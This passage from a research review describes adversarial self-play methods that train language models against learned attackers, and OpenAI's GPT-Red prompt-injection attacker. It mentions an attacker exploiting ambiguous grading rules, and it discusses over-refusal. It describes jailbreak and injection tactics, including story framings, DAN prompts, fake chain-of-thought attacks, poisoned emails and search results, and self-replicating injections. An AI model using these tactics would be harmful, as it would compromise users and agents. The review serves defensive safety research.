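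The defender's main reward has two parts, one for giving a harmless answer and one for refusing or complying correctly. The attacker gets the opposite. If each part is worth 1 point, these are the possible outcomes:

| Prompt, according to the judge | Defender's response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
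| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything therefore loses points on the harmless seeds. Both players also earn a small reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the seed's intent.

The trainer normalizes rewards separately for each role, by subtracting that role's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found this critical for teaching one model two opposite goals. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the defender wins nine games in ten. If the trainer normalized both roles together, every win would count as 1 and every loss as −1. With separate normalization, a win for the defender counts as only 0.33. Its loss counts as −3 and the attacker's win as 3, so training concentrates on the attack that worked.

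### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. The proof uses a simplified reward, in which the defender gets −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal and at least 0 for any other safe response. If one prompt still led to an unsafe response at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's reward at −1. The defender could then raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything, so the game wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

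"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. If the judge overlooks some kind of harm, the theorem doesn't rule out the defender producing it. Under the rewards in the table, a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for harmless earns as much as a refusal. To test whether the gains depended on WildGuard, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% after training with WildGuard and 86.4% for the original model. The gains therefore didn't depend on WildGuard specifically, although two judges can overlook the same kinds of harm.

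In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out another problem, which comes from the reward for refusing. If the attacker sends only requests for which no answer can earn more than the 0 that a refusal earns, the defender can do no better than refuse them all, and the attacker can't push the defender's reward any lower. A useless model that always refuses can therefore be part of an equilibrium. The rewards used in training discourage this outcome, because half of the seeds are harmless and the defender loses points for refusing those.

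The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) note that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. If a prompt produces nine safe answers scored 0.5 each and one unsafe answer scored −1, the average is still positive, at 0.35. The defender has no reason to correct the unsafe answer if the attacker prefers other prompts. Wen and colleagues address this with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. This gives a stronger guarantee, but it assumes much of what safety training is supposed to achieve.

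Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier never settled even though its game had an equilibrium, and a language model is far more complicated. Liu and colleagues stop after 200 training steps. By then the defender gives harmless answers in nearly all games against its own attacker, but other attacks still succeed, which would not happen at a true equilibrium over all prompts with a reliable judge.

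### Fixed prompts or an evolving attacker

To test whether the attacker helps, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with the same reinforcement learning on fixed prompts. They ran both methods with and without auxiliary fine-tuning, which trains the model on 30,000 of its own earlier answers to preserve its conversational ability. The full results were:

| Test | Original | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Fixed prompts, with fine-tuning | Self-play, with fine-tuning |
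|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack success (lower is better)* | | | | | |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench attacks | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest plain requests | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench plain requests | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
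| *Safe responses to harmful requests (higher is better)* | | | | | |
| OR-Bench | 89.3% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| XSTest | 89.0% | 91.3% | 93.7% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 97.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| *Usefulness (higher is better)* | | | | | |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
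| AlpacaEval win rate | 36.9% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play helped most against disguised requests. On plain harmful requests, both self-play and training on fixed prompts left little room for improvement. With fine-tuning, self-play reduced the success of WildJailbreak attacks much more than fixed prompts did. The two methods did equally well on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to act as a character without restrictions. Without fine-tuning, self-play was clearly better on DAN too, but the model became much less helpful in conversation.

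WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds. The test attacks weren't in the training data, but they probably resemble the attacker's rewrites more closely than the DAN prompts do.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an evolving attacker. Liu and colleagues call the fixed prompts a static attack dataset, but their description of the training data suggests these were plain, undisguised requests. Self-play may have done better simply because its defender saw disguised requests. A better control would be to train the defender on a fixed set of disguised requests saved from an early attacker.

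### An attacker facing a frozen defender

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. They asked GPT-4o to sort 248 of the resulting attacks into 35 known tactics, and it assigned 214 of them (86.3%) to one tactic, surrounding the request with a detailed story or setting. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of attacks.

They summarized each distribution by its effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits. An attacker that uses two tactics equally often has an effective number of 2. The effective number was 1.9 for the attacker facing a frozen defender and 4.6 for the self-play attacker.

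A frozen defender never learns to resist a successful trick, so nothing pushes the attacker to stop using it. A defender trained on the resulting attacks would encounter many versions of one trick. The attacker also drifted from its task, and by the end only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's harmful or harmless label.

Self-play seems to preserve the variety of attacks more than increase it. The untrained attacker scored 0.83 on a measure of how much attacks differ in meaning, and the self-play attacker scored 0.87. Liu and colleagues report that the original model predicted the self-play attacks far less well, with a perplexity of 24.7 compared with 8.6. But they attribute the lower figure to the attacker trained against a frozen defender in the main text and to the untrained model in an appendix, so it isn't clear what the comparison shows.

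### Costs, usefulness and attacks that still work

Self-play takes little compute for a method that trains two players. Each run took two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. Without fine-tuning, self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed prompts because the model also had to write the attacks. With fine-tuning, both methods took about three and a half hours for Llama-3.1-8B.

The Qwen models kept their conversational ability, while Llama's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Self-play avoided the extreme over-refusal that Liu and colleagues measured after latent adversarial training. But the 14B model became worse at following precise instructions, such as a required length or format, with its IFEval score falling from 80.4% to 74.3%. Training on fixed prompts caused a similar drop, to 74.6%, so the attacker probably isn't the cause.

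The written reasoning may affect how well the model follows instructions. When Liu and colleagues removed both the reasoning and the fine-tuning, the 14B model scored 79.9% on IFEval. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this simpler version 30.8% of the time, less often than against the full method, and it was almost as good at conversation. Removing the reasoning hurt Llama more. Without it, Llama answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

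Stronger attacks still work against the trained defender. In X-Teaming, an attacking system plans a conversation that leads the defender towards a harmful answer over several turns. It succeeded on 76% of requests to the original 14B model and 66% after self-play. The test had only 50 requests, so the difference is five requests. The defender had trained on single prompts, which may explain its trouble with conversations. It did better against two single-turn attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's fell from 17.0% to 10.5%.

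### Shared weights

Because both roles use the same weights, a training step that improves the defender also changes the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues describe this with two gradients, g_D for the direction that improves the defence and g_A for the direction that improves the attacks. A defender step of size η changes the attacker's performance by about

η · (g_A · g_D)

If g_D = (2, 1), g_A = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1, the change is −0.1, so the attacker gets worse. They argue that such conflicts leave both players mediocre and put too little pressure on the defender.

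Some interference clearly happens. As the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack in 25.3% of cases, apparently because its safety training carried over into that role. The Qwen models refused in at most 0.11% of cases.

To separate the roles without training two full models, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and gave each player its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. This produced stronger attackers. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, their attacker succeeded on 24% of 100 requests, compared with 9% for Self-RedTeam's. The defenders improved less consistently. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often against the adapter method than against Self-RedTeam for the 3B model (72.1% versus 88.5%), but more often for the 7B model (75.6% versus 72.6%) and the 14B model (70.6% versus 66.1%). Training adapters also updates far fewer weights, which could limit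 the defender, so these results don't settle whether sharing weights is harmful.

### AdvGame and non-zero-sum rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, also gives the two models goals that aren't exact opposites.

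For a harmful seed, the defender should deflect, which means offering safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. For a harmless seed, it should comply. The attacker is trained to make the defender comply with harmful seeds and deflect harmless ones. AdvGame is not zero-sum, so an attack that makes the defender produce gibberish helps neither player. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would win, because gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Robey and colleagues had also dropped the zero-sum game for image classifiers, where an attacker could raise the defender's loss without causing an error.

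The judge compares two outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt and then the better attack, and training makes the preferred outputs more likely. The prompts and answers come from copies of the two models that use running averages of their weights, which keeps sudden changes in either model from disrupting the game.

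Paulus and colleagues removed these features one at a time when training Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

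Training against an attacker that kept learning halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks. This is better evidence that an evolving attacker helps than Self-RedTeam's comparison with fixed prompts. But the judge and weight averaging had larger effects, so poor training methods can easily hide the benefit of a better attacker.

AdvGame also did well when Paulus and colleagues ran new attacks on the trained defenders. PAIR succeeded on 45.0% of requests to the original Qwen model, 37.2% after Self-RedTeam training and 7.2% after AdvGame training. GCG succeeded on 61.6%, 23.4% and 25.3%, respectively. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so GCG's suffixes are further from its defender's training data than PAIR's prompts are.

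The results on Llama-3.1-8B were more mixed. AdvGame lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 58.6% to 6.4%, but it lowered the success rate of DAN attacks only from 49.3% to 42.0%. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

### MAGIC and the frozen attacker

MAGIC, the method of Wen and colleagues, also uses separate models for attacker and defender but keeps the main rewards zero-sum. It freezes one model while training the other, then switches. The attacker first learns from worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks.

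Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B against a version of this attacker that stayed frozen:

| Measure | Original model | Frozen attacker | Evolving attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attack success | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 94.0% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 33.7% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

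Here the frozen attacker produced a more robust but less useful defender. Perhaps a defender can handle a frozen attacker by refusing anything that resembles its prompts. That shortcut may work less well against an attacker that keeps changing how it disguises both harmful and harmless requests. This explanation would fit the results, but Wen and colleagues didn't test it directly.

The MAGIC paper also tested attackers against defenders from different stages of training. The attacker improved at first, but then became less and less able to beat the defender. The paper interprets this as the game settling into an equilibrium. However, a defender that resists its training partner can still be vulnerable to other attackers. An attack called AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 54.7% of requests to the MAGIC model, down from 75.0% for the original model, and another called X-Teaming succeeded on 85.4%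 of requests to the MAGIC model.

### When the defender wins too easily

If the attacker starts weak, the defender may win every game, and then neither side learns much. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method, AdvGRPO, runs several games for each request and compares each reward with the group's average. If the defender withstands all the attacks equally well, every reward equals the average and the update is zero.

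They therefore train the attacker alone first, against a frozen GPT-4.1, before the two players train in turns of ten steps each. After this preparation, a 14B attacker succeeded on 79.1% of new requests to GPT-4.1 with a single prompt each. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that had its refusals removed but was not trained to attack succeeded on only 14.1%, so attacking appears to be a skill that a model has to learn.

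Without the preparation, WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender succeeded an average of 32.1% of the time over three runs, compared with 21.8% for the full method. The runs without preparation varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Training against a stronger attacker also seemed to help. Attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time against a 7B defender trained with a 14B attacker, compared with 31.7% for one trained with a 7B attacker. The defender trained with the 14B attacker also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (88.8% instead of 95.6%).

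Preparation could limit what the attacker explores later. *CHASE* (2026) therefore trains both players without showing the attacker any jailbreak templates.

### Alternating in long rounds

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), lets each player adapt for much longer before the other responds. The defender starts as a Llama model already trained with circuit breakers. The attacker is a 32B reasoning model that starts with strategies GPT-4o extracted from ten jailbreak papers.

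In each round, the attacker analyzes its failed attempts, proposes new strategies and tries them on the frozen defender. It stops when it has succeeded on 95% of the requests or after five passes. Along the way, it trains on its successful attacks. The defender then learns to refuse the attacks that worked. Its training restarts from the original model each round to reduce forgetting.

After the first round, the attacker succeeded on 73% of new requests to the original defender. Without further training, it also succeeded on 57% of requests to a model trained with latent adversarial training. A request counted as a success if any of eight prompts worked. Training eventually reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%.

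Role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of the successful attacks in the first round but less than 5% in the second. The defender had learned to block them, and the attacker had switched to abstract technical language and indirect questions.

Wang and colleagues ran only two rounds, too few to show whether the attacker would keep finding new approaches or return to old ones. Long rounds also most resemble the procedure that made the linear classifier cycle. Keeping the earlier attacks should help, but Charles and colleagues showed that even a linear classifier that keeps every attack may need a very large number of rounds.

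### Narrow attackers and forgetful defenders

Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings. Two techniques that encourage more varied wording didn't solve the problem, because the attacker could phrase the same strategy in many ways. The researchers suspect this narrow range is why DAN jailbreaks, which look quite different from the attacker's prompts, still succeeded 24–26% of the time.

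Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, reward variety in strategy instead of wording. They sort attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. The attacker earns a bonus for making the collection of past attacks more even:

bonus = max(0, gain in entropy / largest possible gain)

Suppose the collection holds three attacks in one cell, one in a second cell and none elsewhere. A fourth attack in the first cell earns nothing, another attack in the second cell earns about 0.29, and an attack in an empty cell earns 1. The attacker names its own strategy and could try to earn the bonus with a false label, so Yu and colleagues also check the labels afterwards.

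They address a second problem as well, which is that the defender may become vulnerable to old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. DACE stores successful attacks and mixes some of them into later training. It estimates the threat from each one as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

where s counts its successes and f its failures. A new successful attack starts at 2/3. One refusal lowers it to only 1/2, so the method doesn't discard an attack because the defender was lucky once. Both counts shrink a little in every round, since old results say less about the current defender. Yu and colleagues report broader attacks and better robustness to unfamiliar ones.

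Another option is to vary the opponents. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play on a much larger scale, in which one attacker is trained against a diverse group of defenders.

### Why the results can't be ranked

Four of the studies trained Qwen2.5-7B as the defender and used some of the same tests. These are the results each study reported for its own method:

| Method | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
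|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

The original model is the same in every row, yet its score on WildJailbreak varies by almost 17 percentage points. One likely reason is that different judges scored the answers. Paulus and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the answer was harmful, while Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards. MAGIC may therefore have an advantage in its own tests.

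Other researchers' tests of Self-RedTeam's 7B model show how much the choice of test matters:

| Tested by | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% → 44.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% → 72.6% | 61.3% → 42.3% |

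All four found that self-play helped against WildJailbreak attacks, so that result seems reliable, although the size of the improvement is uncertain. Two of them found no meaningful improvement on DAN.

Copying results between papers makes the problem worse. Paulus and colleagues reported a HarmBench attack success rate of 31.6% for the original model and 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the 16.8% but measured 18.8% for the original model themselves, so in their comparison Self-RedTeam appears to lower the rate by only 2 percentage points.

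The methods also used very different amounts of computation. A Self-RedTeam run took 8–16 GPU-hours, while Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type, or 768 GPU-hours. Part of the AdvGame defender's lead might come from longer training or from its larger judge, a 32B model. Comparisons within one study, such as AdvGame with and without a learning attacker, are therefore more informative than differences between the methods' headline results.

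## GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI described in July 2026. It learned mainly to write prompt injections, by playing against many defenders. According to the paper, *GPT-Red*, this training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which made it the largest published safety training run. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red was no longer learning at that stage, so only its own training was self-play.

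### The threat model

GPT-Red writes both indirect and direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, a user tries to override instructions that should take priority, such as those of an app's developer.

For indirect injections, GPT-Red is allowed to change a few ordinary files or a single tool response, such as one search result or the body of one email. It must not change how the search tool works or edit privileged files, such as those that hold the user's standing instructions for the agent.

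GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text at the point where its attack will go. It can query the defender a limited number of times but has no access to the defender's parameters. After a query, it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, and it often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to each token.

That is more than most real attackers know. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't see what the user asked for, let alone the token probabilities. But a real attacker might plant text in several places at once, which these rules forbid.

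OpenAI built most of the training tasks from ones it already used to teach ordinary skills, such as web research, email and programming. The trainer interrupts a defender partway through a task and lets the attacker edit part of what the defender is about to read. Defenders therefore practise resisting attacks during the kinds of work they will do for users.

### Validity checks and rewards

An attacker that learns from rewards may find ways to win that no real attacker could use, such as rewriting parts of the agent's environment that should be out of reach. Programs and judge models therefore check each attack, and an invalid one earns no reward. Some attacks must match a tool's usual output format or stay within a length limit. If the attacker replaces an image, the new image must still contain the facts the user needs.

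The researchers also trained GPT-Red on some jailbreaks, which have their own checks. These checks reject attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden content and only asks for a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. They also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

Some attackers still learned to exploit ambiguous rules by making requests for which a reasonable answer would fail the automatic check. The defender then lost without doing anything harmful. OpenAI later improved the grading of direct injections to remove such ambiguities, according to the GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the model's safety tests.

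For an indirect injection, the attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves an assigned goal, such as leaking simulated private data. The defender should ignore the injected instructions and complete the user's task. As in AdvGame, the two goals aren't exact opposites. The defender has to finish the task, so it can't succeed by stopping work whenever it reads something suspicious.

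For direct injections, a program checks whether the defender followed the higher-priority instructions, and the attacker's and defender's rewards are often symmetrical. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

### The self-play loop

Each round of training has seven steps:

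1. The trainer chooses a task and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, then submits a final attack.
4. The validity checks accept or reject the attack.
5. The trainer inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Graders determine whether the attack worked and whether the defender completed the task.
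7. Reinforcement learning updates both players.

The trainer discards the defender's responses to the drafts, so the defender learns only from the final attack.

Within a round, GPT-Red searches for an attack on the current defender, as PGD does for images. Its parameters also change between rounds, so it can get better at searching.

The researchers tested the value of this search by giving a frozen attacker the same number of queries in two conditions. Its attempts were independent in the first, while in the second it could build each attempt on the defender's earlier responses. The attacker broke the defender in more test cases in the second condition, especially when it had many queries.

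### A population of defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as attackers in smaller self-play systems had.

Several defenders can change this. Suppose each of three defenders resists a different one of three tricks but falls for the other two. An attacker that always uses the same trick wins two games in three. An attacker that first works out which defender it is facing can win every game.

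To test whether attackers learn to exploit the weaknesses of particular models, the researchers trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that succeeded against each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had learned some weaknesses that not all the defenders shared. The paper doesn't report the same measurement for attackers trained against one defender, so it is hard to say how much training against nine added to the variety of attacks.

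For the full training run, GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and played against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The paper describes the defenders as learning at the same time, but doesn't specify which of these models were updated during the run.

### Frozen and trained attackers

In a smaller controlled experiment, the researchers trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker:

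- a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt
- a frozen model that could also test and refine its attacks on the defender
- an attacker that learned through self-play

The learning attacker started from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to help with any request. The researchers measured the defender's average resistance to direct injections that it hadn't trained on. Self-play raised this resistance fastest and to the highest final level.

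This is a better comparison than Self-RedTeam's, where the fixed prompts were probably plain requests. Here, all three attackers wrote real attacks, and one of the frozen attackers could adapt them to the current defender. The result therefore suggests that training the attacker's parameters adds something beyond search alone.

The tests may favor self-play, though. Most of them use attacks collected from other trained attackers, and these probably resemble the self-play attacker's attacks more than those of a frozen, untrained model. The paper also doesn't report whether the three defenders remained equally useful.

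The comparison also leaves out an attacker frozen after it finished training, the kind OpenAI used for GPT-5.6. MAGIC's experiment included one, and training against it made the defender more robust but less useful.

### Later attackers against earlier defenders

During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell. The researchers explain that the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker switched to another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override instructions and later used more complex strategies, including "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's own written reasoning.

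The same rises and falls could occur if the attacker and defender kept returning to old strategies, as in the linear classifier's game. To check for forgetting, the researchers saved the attacker and defender at different stages of training and tested the attackers against earlier and later defenders.

Early attackers were weak, and later ones almost always did better against every saved defender. If the attacker had kept forgetting old skills, some late versions should have done worse against early defenders. This is good evidence that the attacker made lasting progress, although it comes from one type of direct injection task.

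It is weaker evidence about the defender. Once the attacker stops using a trick, the defender trains against it less and could become vulnerable to it again. Success rates also don't show whether the attacker can still use its old tricks, because a new trick may work on old defenders too.

The researchers also tried training only the attacker. It learned mainly to beat the defender it had trained against and did worse against others. It was more likely to settle on one strategy, as Self-RedTeam's attacker had when it faced a frozen defender.

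### The attacks in GPT-5.6's training

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red finished its own training before it generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI mixed these attacks into the reinforcement learning that also taught GPT-5.6 its other skills.

It isn't clear how much the attacks adapted to GPT-5.6 as it changed. If GPT-Red tested its draft attacks on the current version of GPT-5.6, it could target new weaknesses as they appeared, as a recomputed attack does. If it wrote the attacks earlier against other models, they were a fixed set that couldn't respond to those changes.

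Some details suggest that the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on a fixed set of attacks. They measured how often each attack in a collection succeeded against an unnamed "defender model", then trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded less often. But they also describe generating attacks during GPT-5.6's training, so they may have added new ones. They don't give the number of attacks or their share of the training data.

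Attacker and defender also adapt to each other more slowly, across generations of models. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for previous GPT models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which then helps train the next model. Over many alternating rounds, the two sides can return to earlier strategies without making progress, but GPT-Red trained against several generations of models, which should make it less likely to forget how to beat the older ones.

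### GPT-5.6's results

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of attack that it had kept out of training:

| Test | Source of attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and agentic programming | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Indirect injection exercise | GPT-Red, with queries to the defender | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Indirect injections from a 2025 competition | People | None succeeded |
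| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | An attacker specialized in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first test uses the stronger half of the ranked attacks. For example, if four attacks had succeeded in 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of trials, GPT-5.6 would have trained on the first two and been tested on the last two. OpenAI also excluded from training one dataset from each general area, such as web search, and all the agentic programming tasks. The results show that GPT-5.6 learned more than how to recognize its training examples, but that a substantial share of the strongest attacks still worked.

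In the exercise, GPT-Red made new attacks on each model and could refine them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates of 3.77% for Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% for Terra, and 2.94% for Luna. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol.

These figures are success rates per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. The 3.77% rate therefore can't be compared directly with the announcement's per-scenario results, in which GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 and people succeeded in 13%.

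The 13% also makes the perfect score on human attacks less impressive, since GPT-5.1 already resisted most of them. The human attacks were old, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6.

### How much came from GPT-Red?

The main problem with these results is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the tests. Five of the six tests of direct injection came from OpenAI's automated attackers. The sixth, TensorTrust, uses attacks that people wrote in an online game. GPT-5.6 improved on all six, but a model may learn to resist one attacker's methods without becoming equally robust to other attackers.

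The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% illustrates this. An early version of GPT-Red found fake chain-of-thought attacks, and OpenAI then used GPT-Red and its predecessors in training. The test therefore measures resistance to a class of attack OpenAI already knew about. The test is still useful because outside researchers found the same class independently, and real attackers could too.

Another problem is that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways besides GPT-Red. OpenAI hasn't published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, which would be the most direct way to measure their effect. Scores on older tests with known attacks show how much other changes might matter. These are the shares of attacks that each model resisted:

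| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

Most of the improvement on connected services came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI first used GPT-Red's predecessors for GPT-5.3, as the announcement states, this improvement had another cause. The test has since become too easy to show differences between models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update, the new version of Sol scored 100%, the same as an earlier GPT-5.5 model.

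The jailbreak results are some indirect evidence that GPT-Red contributed to the gains on prompt injection. In multi-turn jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessors, although OpenAI considers these results preliminary. If general improvements in ability had caused the prompt injection gains, the jailbreak results might have improved too. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. This pattern suggests that training aimed at prompt injection mattered, but it doesn't show whether the gains came from GPT-Red's attacks or from other training with the same aim.

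OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did well on tests of over-refusal, but the announcement gives no scores. For an agent, such tests should include harmless instructions in outside material, such as a recipe on a web page that the user asks it to follow. An agent that ignored all instructions in outside material would resist injections but often fail at its tasks.

### Later models and outside tests

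OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI says it continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach and reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attempts fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

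The improvement may not extend to every later model. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which were again 99.99% for resistance to direct injections but 97.13% for indirect injections. If OpenAI used the same test, GPT-6 Sol's score on indirect injections is closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's than to Astra's.

OpenAI did more to separate training from testing in Astra's jailbreak tests. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The attackers in the multi-turn tests were also new to Astra and quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models in the multi-turn tests, which is some evidence that its robustness extends beyond familiar attackers. But these tests cover only jailbreaks, so the same doubt remains about prompt injection.

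The best outside evidence on prompt injection comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. It worked with OpenAI to test both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

These attacks didn't come from OpenAI's own tests, so the result supports the claim that Astra is more robust. But the Astra version had safeguards enabled, and the system card doesn't specify whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same protection. The attacks also date from early 2026, before Astra's release, so attackers who adapt to Astra might do better.

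Gray Swan counted a scenario as broken if any of the 15 attempts worked, so its 27.0% is consistent with the much lower rate in OpenAI's exercise. The result still shows that a persistent attacker could often get past GPT-5.6 with attacks from outside OpenAI.

Security companies still report successful attacks on the newest models. PromptArmor, for example, reports that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its test based on long business tasks, succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses.

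GPT-Red is still weak at attacks that take several exchanges and has limited ability with images, so OpenAI will keep using human testers for both, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-Red also continues to find new kinds of attack. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes simulations in which agents copied an injection into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such attacks.
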